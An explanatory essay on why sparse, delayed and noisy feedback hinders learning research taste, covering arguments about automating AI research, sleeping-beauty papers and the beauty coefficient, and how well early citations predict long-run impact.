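# Sparse, Delayed and Noisy Feedback as an Obstacle to Learning Research Taste

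## How research judgment is learned from outcomes

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, experiments and interpretations are worth pursuing before anyone knows the result. A researcher without it can work as hard as one who keeps finding good questions, but on questions that lead nowhere. The usual account is that people acquire it slowly, through experience, because feedback on the value of a research direction is rare, late and affected by luck.

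How people or AI systems learn research judgment has become a practical question in machine learning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If those systems could also choose what to work on, little of the research process would remain for people to do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and executing them, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said that an AI system can generate any number of ideas, but that telling the good ones from the bad is difficult.

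### Strategic and experimental taste

Research taste includes strategic taste, which guides the choice of problems and directions, and experimental taste, which guides the design of experiments and the interpretation of their results once the problem is chosen.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental taste, includes a sample task that illustrates the difference between experimental and strategic taste. A researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error across the nine languages. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, yet both languages count equally. If each language gets an equal share, the model reads the entire Zulu pool between four and five times. The researcher needs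 experimental taste to judge whether that is too much repetition, and whether it would be better to remove the cookie notices first or to use an early run to measure how much the score varies by chance. Whether anybody should spend a year on data selection for small languages instead of working on a new model architecture is a question of strategic taste, which the task does not score.

Skill at designing studies does not guarantee skill at choosing research questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

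### The learning loop

A researcher learns from outcomes by choosing something to do, doing it, observing the outcome, working out how much of the outcome to credit to the choice, and revising the judgment behind that choice. The revised judgment then guides the next choice.

In the Zulu example, the researcher changes one thing, trains the model and reads the score within hours. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the strongest human experts on their benchmark measured the spread between identical runs in their first experiment, and later threw out any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. These experts also tended to change one thing per experiment, so they knew which change to credit. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, and it bundled several training runs together. Psychologists call a setting with prompt and accurate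 outcomes a kind environment, as opposed to a wicked one.

Now take the decision to spend several years on data selection. The same steps apply, and each has its own way of going wrong.

Acting on research judgment gives sparse feedback, meaning few informative outcomes per decision or per year of work. A research direction takes years, so a researcher can pursue only a handful in a career and gets no outcomes from the directions they turned down.

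*Observing* suffers from delay. The paper may appear in a year, but its long-run value, or what it contributes over years or decades, can't be observed yet. In an extreme case, the verification loop on conceptual breakthroughs can be a century long, according to a chapter heading in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson.

*Crediting* suffers from confounding, where a third factor affects both which research people choose and how well it does. Suppose that famous laboratories with large computing budgets favour data selection, and that their papers do well. Their fame and budgets may explain both the choice and the success. More data of the same kind would only make the wrong lesson, that data selection caused the success, look better supported.

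*Revising* is made harder by noise, which is variation in the outcome unrelated to the quality of the decision, for example because a reviewer was tired or a rival group published a week earlier. Noise averages out over many outcomes, but after only one or two, a learner should hardly change their mind.

Drift, or change over time in what makes research valuable, can make past lessons less useful for the *next choice*. A lesson about which web pages help a tiny model may be out of date once everyone trains models thousands of times larger. Drift also makes delay worse, because the longer an outcome takes to arrive, the more the field has changed by the time anyone can use it.

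### Four levels of decision

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda thinks people mostly learn research taste rather than being born with it. He argues that learning speed depends on feedback loops, and that taste "has very slow ones". He adds that the speed varies a great deal with the decision. An experiment can return a result within hours or days, while it can take months to find out whether a research idea was any good.

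| Level | Example of a decision | Usual wait for an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Which learning rate to use; how often to repeat the Zulu text | Minutes to hours |
| Experiment | Whether to test a quality filter or a new mix of languages next | Hours to days; months for the largest training runs |
| Project | Whether to spend half a year on data selection for small languages | Months to a couple of years |
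| Multi-year agenda | Whether to build a research group around data or around architectures | Years to decades |

Experimental taste covers settings and experiments, while strategic taste covers projects and agendas. The waits for feedback are approximate, and the two categories overlap. For example, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of the tasks that make up AI research, lists whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe (a way of refining a model after its main training run) as a decision that needs taste. Scaling up the recipe could mean one more experiment or half a year's work for a team.

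The levels are also nested. In interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight AI researchers and engineers described work in which a bug or surprising result in one experiment sets off a smaller round of hypotheses and tests, and sometimes changes the larger question. One of them called the choice of topic "such high leverage", because a dull topic lowers the value of all the work that follows. So the most consequential decisions take the longest to produce feedback, and their outcomes also depend on hundreds of smaller decisions made along the way.

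### The argument that taste comes last

Written out in full, the obstacle is an argument about the order in which AI systems will take over the work of AI research.

1. Choosing good problems takes judgment that nobody can yet write down as rules, so a learner has to get it from cases: choices, together with what came of them.
2. The right standard for a choice of problem is its long-run value, and outcomes of that sort are few and late.
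3. The outcomes that do arrive also reflect luck, fame and budgets, and the field has usually moved on by then.
4. No proxy (a signal available early, such as a review score, early citations or a small experiment) tracks long-run value closely enough to take its place.
5. Faster thinking and more computing power do not make the real outcomes arrive sooner or cleaner, so AI systems face the same shortage as people.
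6. Coding, debugging and tuning produce quick, checkable outcomes in great numbers, and AI systems improve fastest at work of that kind.
7. Therefore taste will be among the last parts of AI research to yield to automation.

The history of science gives Premise 1 some plausibility. Patel, introducing an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao on the Dwarkesh Podcast, attributed the survival of good theories to judgment and heuristics that we cannot articulate, "much less codify into an RL loop" (reinforcement learning, or training by reward). But learners can also learn from other people's cases. Nanda advises junior researchers to rely on a mentor and to guess the mentor's answer before asking for it, which gives them feedback in minutes instead of months. The published literature gives a language model something similar. Such imitation should bring a learner much of the way to the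 mentor's level. It is less clear how much it helps when mentors disagree, or when the field has moved away from the cases the mentor learned from.

The main objection, to premise 5, is that AI systems can learn from far more experiments than any person will ever run, so the shortage of outcomes that limits human researchers need not limit them. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, point out that AI agents doing AI research can rapidly test changes and see which ones speed up their own progress, while agents doing biology might have to rely on slower and noisier feedback from the physical world. Anthropic has built teams of automated researchers that work in parallel and share their findings, and suggests that thousands of them could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

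This reply is strong for choices about settings and experiments, but weaker for higher-level choices. A thousand parallel agents still have to wait for a training run that takes three months, and Chan and colleagues themselves list such runs among the things that could slow progress. The wait is longer for a research agenda, because its value depends on what other people later build on it. Anthropic also presents its automated researchers as a way to free people for the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment".

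Premise 4 can also be challenged. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citation records to judge which research has more potential for impact. Its judgments improved with more data and larger models, and carried over to later years and unfamiliar fields. The gains also held when the papers being compared were matched on author, institution, date and topic, a step meant to reduce confounding. If this holds up, a learner that can draw on every researcher's outcomes avoids the scarcity that a single researcher faces. However, citations are an imperfect measure of long-run value. A second model used this judge to learn to propose ideas, but its proposals were also evaluated by judging their potential, and there is no record yet of what they led to.

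Half of the conclusion already looks wrong. In 2024, Owen's interviewees considered both analysing results and choosing a research direction hard to automate, and they unanimously expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging. Two years later, Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on designing experiments and interpreting their results, with a separate agent writing the code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed the equivalent of 2.3 times less computation than the best human expert on each task to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The conditions were favourable, with a single processor and scoring that typically took under ten minutes. Still, the tasks test experimental taste, so the numbered argument can hold only if it is limited to strategic taste.

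The evidence there is more favourable to it. Besides the result from Hall and Myers, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by language-model agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish in 2026, and the agents fell well short of the human communities' taste. However, this comparison would also penalise an agent with better judgment than the field, because such an agent would propose things the field did not publish. Nor does a present gap show that missing feedback is the cause, since developers may not have trained for this skill yet.

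### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Much of the dispute is about how closely an early signal tracks a later outcome. The usual measure is the correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation.

Pairwise accuracy is easier to picture as a decision than a correlation is. It measures how often a judge or a proxy picks the better of two options, where 50% is chance. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of task. A model reads two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks, and running both ideas shows whether it was right. Such outcomes could also serve as training data.

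Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, supplied the conversion between the two measures. For two normally distributed quantities with correlation r,

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula has a short geometric proof. Let D be the difference between two projects' proxy scores and E the difference between their true values, each scaled to have variance 1. D and E have the same correlation r as the proxy and the true value, and the proxy picks the right project whenever D and E have the same sign. We can write E as rD + √(1 − r²)F, where F is independent of D. The point (D, F) is then equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. D is positive on one half of the plane, and E is positive on another half, rotated from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The signs therefore disagree in two opposite wedges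 of that angle, which together make up a fraction arccos(r)/π of the full circle, so the proxy picks the right project with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

Wuensch's teaching note on the statistic, *CL* (2015), illustrates it with Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, where r was 0.40. At that correlation, the taller of two fathers has a 63% chance of having the taller son.

| Correlation r | Pairwise accuracy | Share of variance in common (r²) |
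|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 36% |
| 0.81 | 80% | 66% |

Suppose an outcome is the quality of a decision plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then r², in the last column, is also the fraction of any surprise in the outcome that a learner should attribute to the quality of the decision. At r = 0.2, the noise has 24 times the variance of the quality, so if a project does ten points better than average, the learner should raise their estimate of the decision's quality by 0.4 points.

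Research outcomes such as citation counts are far from normally distributed, with most papers getting few citations and a handful getting thousands. Because pairwise accuracy depends only on which option ranks higher, the formula can be applied to the logarithms of the outcomes instead, provided those are roughly normal. A more serious limitation is that pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally. One doctoral student interviewed by Field and colleagues described research ideas as having a long tail, with most of them mediocre and a few highly influential. A judge could rank the mediocre ideas quite well, miss the single idea that founds a new field, and still get a respectable score.

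## Papers recognised decades after publication

Delay is the easiest part of the problem to measure, because citation databases record the year of each citation. Most papers collect their citations within a few years, but a small number go almost unnoticed for years or decades first. Bibliometricians, who study science by counting publications and citations, call this delayed recognition. Their standard example is Gregor Mendel's work on plant heredity, which other scientists took 34 years to recognise. Anyone who judged Mendel's choice of problem by its reception in the first twenty years would have badly underrated it. If many valuable papers were recognised this late, researchers could learn little strategic taste from early feedback.

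### From Garfield's cases to van Raan's measures

The idea goes back to Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index. Mir and Ausloos (2025) retrace his work on it in *Forsaking your own*. Garfield wrote about Mendel's supposed neglect in 1970 and introduced the term "delayed recognition" in 1980. He later asked readers of his magazine to send in examples, which he checked against the index. In *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy*, Garfield (1990) looked for papers with no more than 10 citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age 20. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in his index met both criteria.

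He later became a sceptic. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, drew on a survey of about 450,000 papers from 1980 by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better late than never?* Only 60 of those papers had at most one citation in their first three years and then became highly cited by 2000, which is 1.3 in every 10,000. (Garfield's own 1980 article on delayed recognition was slow to catch on too. Mir and Ausloos found that other researchers had cited it only ten times by the end of 2004.)

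The current name dates from the same year. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004), a bibliometrician at Leiden University, called a paper of this kind a sleeping beauty, and the later paper that draws attention to it the prince. He measured three things, leaving out authors' citations of their own work:

- *Length of sleep*: how many years the quiet period lasts. He looked at periods of five to ten years.
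- *Depth of sleep*: the average number of citations a year in that period. At most one is a deep sleep, and between one and two a less deep one.
- *Intensity of awakening*: the number of citations a year in the four years that follow.

Of roughly a million articles from 1988, van Raan found 41 that were rarely cited for ten years and then got 21 to 30 citations in the next four. Only seven got more than 30. He also fitted a formula in which the number of these "sleeping beauties" is proportional to the length of sleep to the power −2.7 and the citation rate after awakening to the power −6.6. Doubling the required sleep therefore cuts the number of cases by a factor of about 6.5, and doubling the required citation rate cuts it almost a hundredfold.

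His most extreme case was a 1986 paper by Larry Romans on supergravity in ten dimensions, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in four. String theorists had rediscovered the same phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague remembered Romans's paper. According to *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019), some later citations come from researchers in fields such as management science and marketing, who cite the paper in work on identifying sleeping beauties rather than for its physics.

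### The beauty coefficient

The number of sleeping beauties in these studies depends heavily on thresholds that somebody had to choose. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the thresholds with a single number, the beauty coefficient B. Let c(t) be a paper's citations in year t after publication, and let m be the year with the most citations. Then

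B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)), summed from t = 0 to t = m,

where ℓ(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t/m.

The term ℓ(t) is a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations at the peak. The numerator is the gap between that line and the actual count. The denominator divides the gap by the year's citations, or by 1 if there were none, so a gap counts for less in a year when people were already citing the paper. Nothing after the peak affects B. Take a paper with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10:

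| Year t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations c(t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Line ℓ(t) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gap divided by max(1, c(t)) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The last row adds up to B = 20. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations is on the line every year, so its B is 0. A paper with 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10 has the same peak, but its B is only 6 because the gaps are smaller and the formula halves each of them. A paper that rises fast and then levels off has a negative B. Ke and colleagues also define an awakening year, when the citation curve is farthest from the line. In the table, that is year 4, just before the jump.

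For a paper with no citations before its peak, the sum simplifies to c(m) × (m − 1)/2. B therefore grows with the length of the sleep and the height of the peak. Ke and colleagues warn that this makes comparisons across fields and periods risky, because citation habits differ. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025).

### What 22 million papers showed

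Ke and colleagues computed B for 22.4 million papers in the Web of Science, a citation database that covers the natural and social sciences, and for about 385,000 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. The papers spanned more than a century, and each had at least one citation. Most had a low B, but the values varied continuously over several orders of magnitude, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Ke and colleagues concluded that the phenomenon "is not exceptional".

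The apparent contradiction with Glänzel and Garfield comes mostly from where one sets the threshold for delayed recognition. The top 1% of papers in the Web of Science starts at a B of about 33. A paper with no citations until year ten, and then eight in that year, scores 36. So mild delay is common, but it is still rare for a paper to go unnoticed for a long time and then become famous.

Ke and colleagues also used the physics papers to test whether chance could produce these histories. First they swapped citations at random between papers, keeping each paper's total and the order of publication. No paper in the reshuffled data had a B above 30, while a real 1951 paper on magnetism had 1,722. Then they rebuilt the network by preferential attachment, in which papers with more citations are more likely to get new ones, and again the high values disappeared. So neither process is enough to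 explain long sleeps. Ke and colleagues left open whether they could be explained better by a richer model, in which papers also differ in quality and lose appeal as they age.

Physics, chemistry and mathematics produced the most cases in the top 0.1%, and multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science* ranked third among the subject categories. The awakening often came from other disciplines, which supplied at least three quarters of the citations for about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest B. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, ranked second on the whole list, became popular in the 2000s because it was useful for making graphene.

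### Sleeping papers and technology

Many sleeping beauties appear to be applied research rather than abstract theory. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) identified 389 physics papers from 1980 to 1994 that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and at least five a year for the next ten. Of these, 53% were in journals with an applied label, such as applied physics or materials science. First results for chemistry gave 70%. These shares are rough because the labels describe journals rather than individual papers. One example is a 1994 theoretical paper on sheets of silicon atoms by two researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT, whose citations rose sharply about 15 years later when graphene researchers became interested.

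Patent citations are a more direct sign of use. In *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016), patents cited 16% of the sleeping papers in physics, 23% in chemistry and 29% in engineering and computer science, against about 4% of all papers. On average, the first patent citation came 12 to 14 years after publication. The 4% is a low baseline because it includes the many papers that are never cited much. A comparison with papers that ended up equally well cited would be fairer.

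Van Raan also noticed that the wait for a patent citation seemed to shrink by about five years between papers from the early 1980s and those from the early 1990s. Some or all of this could be an artefact, because patents had less than 20 years to cite a 1994 paper before the data ended, but more than 30 to cite a 1980 paper.

Late recognition by scientists is also largely unrelated to late recognition by inventors. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) computed B twice for about 853,000 papers, once from citations in papers and once from citations in patents. The rank correlation between the two was 0.09, which corresponds to scientists and inventors agreeing on which of two papers took longer to recognise roughly 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

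### Misjudged, or not yet useful

A late burst of citations need not mean that anyone misjudged the work. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points has a B of 3,978 and an awakening year of 2002. It describes what became principal component analysis, a way of summarising many variables with a few. Researchers became more likely to cite Pearson for a method that was already widely used. According to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023), basic statistics courses were already teaching it by 2002, and researchers from psychology to palaeontology used it.

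The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete description of reality, has a B of 2,258 and an awakening year of 1994. It was not overlooked either, since it set off a long argument between Einstein and Niels Bohr and was reported in the *New York Times*. But physicists could do little with it. John Bell worked out how measurements could decide the question only in 1964, and convincing experiments needed the laser physics of the early 1980s.

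Two of Garfield's cases show the contrast more clearly. In 1948 Raymond Ahlquist proposed that adrenaline-like drugs act on two kinds of receptor. One journal rejected the paper, and Ahlquist later explained that the concept did not fit ideas that had developed since 1890. In 1951 Thomas Anderson published a method for preparing specimens for the electron microscope. Microscopists knew about it from his talks but had little use for it until scanning electron microscopes became practical in the late 1960s.

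These cases are very different for someone trying to learn taste. Ahlquist's critics could have judged the idea better at the time, and a learner who trusted their reaction would have picked up their prejudice. The slow uptake of Anderson's method fairly reflected how useful it was in the 1950s, and its later success depended on an instrument that was not yet practical. Unless Anderson could have foreseen that instrument, most of the later success is noise as feedback on the original decision, and a learner would have learned little more by waiting 20 years for the "true" outcome.

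Nobody seems to have counted how many sleeping beauties fall on each side, and Ke and colleagues say a full answer would require examining each case. The indirect evidence leans towards a lack of uses, because many of the citations come from other disciplines and the original field may have been right that it had no need for the paper. Obscurity looks like a weak explanation, at least in physics, where van Raan found MIT and Cambridge at the top of the list of institutions that produced them.

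Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2020), in *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective*, examined 940 million pairs of papers that other papers had cited together. They found 1,196 pairs that had hardly any joint citations for at least ten years before those citations rose sharply. Those pairs involved 1,267 papers, of which only 128 were sleeping beauties themselves. In most cases, then, the delay was in combining the papers rather than in recognising each one.

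### How much value arrives late

The importance of sleeping beauties for learning taste depends on their share of all valuable work, which can be roughly estimated from the citations of the 1980 papers. A quarter of the 450,000 papers had more than 15 citations each by 2000, which makes at least 1.8 million citations. Even if each of the 60 late successes had 250, together they would account for less than 1% of that total.

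Medicine gives a similar figure. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research Technological Relevance, High Scientific Impact*, found 343 sleeping beauties from 2000, papers that were rarely cited for five years and then cited much more. Of these, 57% ended up in the most-cited tenth of that year's medical papers, but they make up about 0.7% of the roughly 29,000 papers in that tenth. Garfield's share is higher, at 20 out of 750 or nearly 3%, but his rule allowed up to ten citations a year at age ten, so it could include papers that were hardly neglected.

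The base rates also suggest that long neglect is evidence about a paper's value. Van Raan's 389 physics papers came from about a million that received equally little attention in their first ten years, so roughly one in 2,700 was recognised later. He told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that most unnoticed articles will stay unnoticed "simply because they are not interesting". On this evidence, a researcher whose paper has long gone unnoticed should usually conclude that it was not very valuable, and cases of delayed recognition do not by themselves show that early feedback is useless.

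These shares may be too low, for three reasons. A 20-year window would miss Pearson and Einstein. Citation counts treat every use as equal, so if one late paper opens up an industry, its share of the value could be far larger than its share of the citations. The studies also include only published work, and researchers who drop a promising direction because the first response was cold may leave no paper to rediscover.

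Some papers do well at once and then collect more citations every year for decades. Van Raan calls these classics and leaves them out. They cause less trouble for learning research taste because, although much of their value arrives late, their early reception was already a good indication of it.

### Computer science

There is less evidence for engineering and computer science. Van Raan, who combined the two fields, found 367 sleeping beauties among about 1.16 million papers with equally few early citations, a slightly lower rate than in physics. Companies, most often IBM, produced several of them. Within computer science, sleeping beauties tend to come from algorithms and theory and from scientific computing, where researchers in another subfield can find a new use for a general method years later.

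Some of these papers came from outside the field that later recognised them. Gershon Buchsbaum's 1980 model of how the eye judges the colour of objects had a single citation in 1984, but 128 papers cited it after 1988 because it gave a mathematical basis for a popular way of correcting colours in images. According to Ke and colleagues, Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small social group went nearly unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for algorithms that find communities in networks. Anthropologists in 1977 could not reasonably have been expected to predict that use.

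None of this is strong evidence about machine learning. Van Raan's papers all date from before 1995, and his figures mix computer science with the rest of engineering. Neural networks are the obvious candidate for delayed recognition in machine learning, but they were a research programme of many papers over several decades, and B measures only one paper at a time.

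## How well early citations predict later ones

Because delayed recognition is rare, early citations could still be a good guide to most papers. Jian Wang, a bibliometrician, tested this in 2013 on all 1980 papers in the Web of Science. He found that the rank correlation between a paper's early citations and its total after 31 years was 0.266 in year 1 and 0.756 in year 3 (quoted in Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2015, *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*). These correlations correspond to pairwise accuracies of roughly 59% and 78%, ignoring ties, which are common in the first year because so many papers have no citations yet.

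A newer test gives similar figures. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, followed 293,538 papers from 2010 to 2012 with at least one author in Italy, and divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Citations in the publication year had a correlation of 0.39 with citations after 11 years. Two years later the correlation was 0.72. (Their regressions also explain 67% of the variance from publication-year citations and field alone, which is hard to square with a correlation of 0.39, so the correlations look like the safer guide.)

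These correlations are somewhat inflated because the long-run total includes the early citations. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) avoids this overlap by comparing citations from separate years. It uses 3,710 computational linguistics papers from the ACL Anthology and about a million papers from PubMed, a biomedical database, all from 2016.

| Year of early citations | Correlation with 2023 citations, ACL | Correlation with 2023 citations, PubMed |
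|---|---|---|
| 2016 (publication year) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2017 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 2018 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2019 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Early citations do predict later ones, and most of the improvement in prediction comes from waiting one or two years. Citations from the publication year are a poor guide, partly because a paper published in December has only a few weeks to collect them. How long to wait also depends on the field. Stegehuis and colleagues found that first-year citations matter more for long-run impact in physics than in biology or chemistry.

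### The model of Wang, Song and Barabási

Correlations describe a whole population of papers. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tried to forecast the citations of individual ones. (This is Dashun Wang, not Jian Wang.) Their model combines three mechanisms:

- *Preferential attachment*: citations attract more citations, as in the simulation by Ke and colleagues.
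- *Ageing*: a paper's novelty fades. Its chance of a new citation rises and then falls with age, following a bell curve in the logarithm of time.
- *Fitness*: some papers get a stronger response than others. Wang, Song and Barabási treat fitness as the community's response to a paper and make no attempt to measure its intrinsic value.

Together these give a formula for the total citations c(t) that a paper has collected by time t:

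c(t) = m × [exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and m is the average number of references in a new paper, set to 30 throughout. The formula solves a growth equation in which the citation rate is λ × [c(t) + m] × P(t), where P(t) is the ageing curve. Dividing both sides by c(t) + m and integrating gives ln[(c(t) + m)/m] = λΦ. Citations therefore grow like compound interest at a declining rate, and the added m lets an uncited paper get its first citation.

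Each paper has its own values of the other three parameters:

- λ, the relative fitness, sets the lifetime total. As Φ approaches 1, c(t) approaches m(e^λ − 1), which is about 52 citations for λ = 1, 192 for λ = 2 and 573 for λ = 3.
- μ, the immediacy, sets the timing. A paper collects the bulk of its citations in a time of about e^μ.
- σ, the longevity, sets how slowly the citations tail off.

For one physics paper, the best fit was λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. If time is in days, e^μ is about 4.4 years. The formula then gives 33 citations after two years, 113 after five, 422 after 30 and 499 in the end.

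Neither μ nor σ affects the lifetime total. If the model is right, a two-year count doesn't separate how well a paper will be received from how quickly the response comes. Wang, Song and Barabási found that papers with the same count at year two had different counts later. Papers with λ close to 1 in *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B* gathered citations at different speeds at first but had similar totals by year 20.

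### The dispute over its forecasts

Wang, Song and Barabási tested the model's forecasts by fitting it to the first five years of citations for *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers were within the predicted range of two standard deviations either side of the most likely path. Three older growth curves each underestimated more than half of the papers by more than two standard deviations. The 93.5% is evidence that the model's stated uncertainty was about right, but not that it was small, since a wide enough range would contain almost any outcome.

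Jian Wang, Mei and Hicks tried to replicate the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014). They reported that the model gave 14.75% of papers unreasonable parameters, with μ above 5 and λ above 10, and enormous prediction errors. If time is in years, μ = 5 means that the bulk of a paper's citations take about 150 years to arrive, and λ = 10 means a lifetime total of more than 660,000 citations. They also found that the short-term citation count alone predicted long-run citations better than the model did.

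The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting. With only a few years of data, a paper whose citations are still climbing can fit either a moderate λ with an early peak or a huge λ with a peak far in the future. Regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, removes the problem. They added that their model beat the plain count with or without this fix, which contradicts the critics.

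Later work doesn't settle the matter. The survey *Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science* (2020) describes the model as less accurate for highly cited papers and reports that an extension did better. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) found that the model forecast some classes of paper remarkably well. But *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (2019) argues that early luck brings a paper further citations, which makes long-term forecasts for a single paper "almost futile" and limits useful ones to two or three years. This is compatible with the high correlations above, because early citation counts can rank a million papers fairly well and still be far off for any one of them.

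The dispute may not matter much to someone learning research taste. If an elaborate model and a plain citation count perform so similarly that researchers disagree about which predicts better, the count probably contains most of the usable information.

### Forecasting a range instead of a number

Stegehuis and colleagues gave up on predicting a single number and predicted a probability distribution. They used two inputs: a paper's citations by the end of the year after publication (c₁) and its journal's impact factor (IF), which is the average number of citations to the journal's recent papers. For each quantile p, they fitted

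q(p) = C × IF^β × (c₁ + 0.5)^γ

with separate values of C, β and γ. The 0.95 quantile, for example, is the number of later citations that 95% of papers with those inputs will not exceed.

On 56,207 physics papers from 1984, using both inputs worked better than using either alone. But β and γ were smaller at the higher quantiles, so early signals had less influence on how well the most successful papers did. Even among papers with the same number of early citations, the later counts had a heavy tail, with a few papers far ahead of the rest.

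They also tested whether the method still worked when citation patterns drifted over time. A model fitted to physics papers from 1990 should have put half of the papers from 2000 below its predicted median, but only about 43% were below it, probably because reference lists had grown longer and papers were collecting more citations on average. Dividing all the quantities by their yearly averages fixed the problem because the drift affected the whole scale. This correction would not help if the kind of work that attracts citations had changed.

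### Early citations against venue

Researchers often judge a new paper by where it appeared. Church and colleagues found that venue was a much weaker predictor of later citations than early citations were. Among the ACL papers, appearing at the main ACL conference correlated at most 0.14 with citations in any year from 2016 to 2019. In a regression using both signals, ten or more citations in the year after publication raised a 2016 paper's predicted rank three years later by about 55 percentile points. Appearing in TACL, the journal with the largest venue effect, raised it by about 7.

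The comparison slightly understates how well venue predicts citations, because a yes-or-no variable that applies to a tenth of the papers can't correlate very highly with a skewed count. Main-conference papers from 2016 averaged 18.7 citations in 2020, compared with 3.8 for workshop papers. Venue is also known about a year sooner. Abramo and colleagues found that the impact factor helps most when a paper has very few citations, and that its weight falls to zero by year four.

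*PreScience* (2026) predicted citations from information available at publication. The predictions of its best method had a rank correlation of 0.53 with citations over the next 12 months, but first-year citations are only a weak proxy for later ones.

### Novel work on a short window

A good average correlation can hide large errors for particular kinds of work. Wang, Song and Barabási point out that the link between early and late citations breaks down for the papers with the most citations in the long run, which are the ones strategic taste most needs to find.

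Novel papers are a clear example. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied 1,056,936 articles from 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more weight for pairs from distant areas. Only 11% of papers had any new pair. Highly novel papers, the top 1% of their field on this measure, differed from comparable papers with no new pairs in several ways:

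- Their citation counts over 14 years were 15% more dispersed.
- Their odds of being in the most-cited 1% after 14 years were 40% higher.
- They were less likely to be in the most-cited 1% during the first three years, and more likely from the fourth year on.
- They appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower.

Moderately novel papers took even longer, showing an advantage only with citation windows of at least nine years. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) summarises the usual advice as a window of at least three to five years, which may be enough for highly novel papers but not for moderately novel ones.

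Suppose a learner gets a reward whenever a paper is in the most-cited 1% after three years, and that 1% of ordinary papers and 0.8% of highly novel ones reach this threshold (the 0.8% is made up). The learner will conclude that novelty reduces the chance of success by a fifth. After 14 years, the figures would be about 1% and 1.4%, so novelty raises the chance by two fifths. As with confounding, more papers won't correct the mistake. Once the learner stops choosing novel projects, it also stops producing the outcomes that could have corrected its estimate.

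A learner could correct this bias by using older papers with complete citation histories to estimate how much novel work usually gains after year three, then adding that to the early scores of novel papers. This works only for traits that someone has thought to measure, and only if the pattern holds for new papers. New journal pairs are a rough measure of novelty and may partly identify interdisciplinary work. That would fit the study's finding that novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own.

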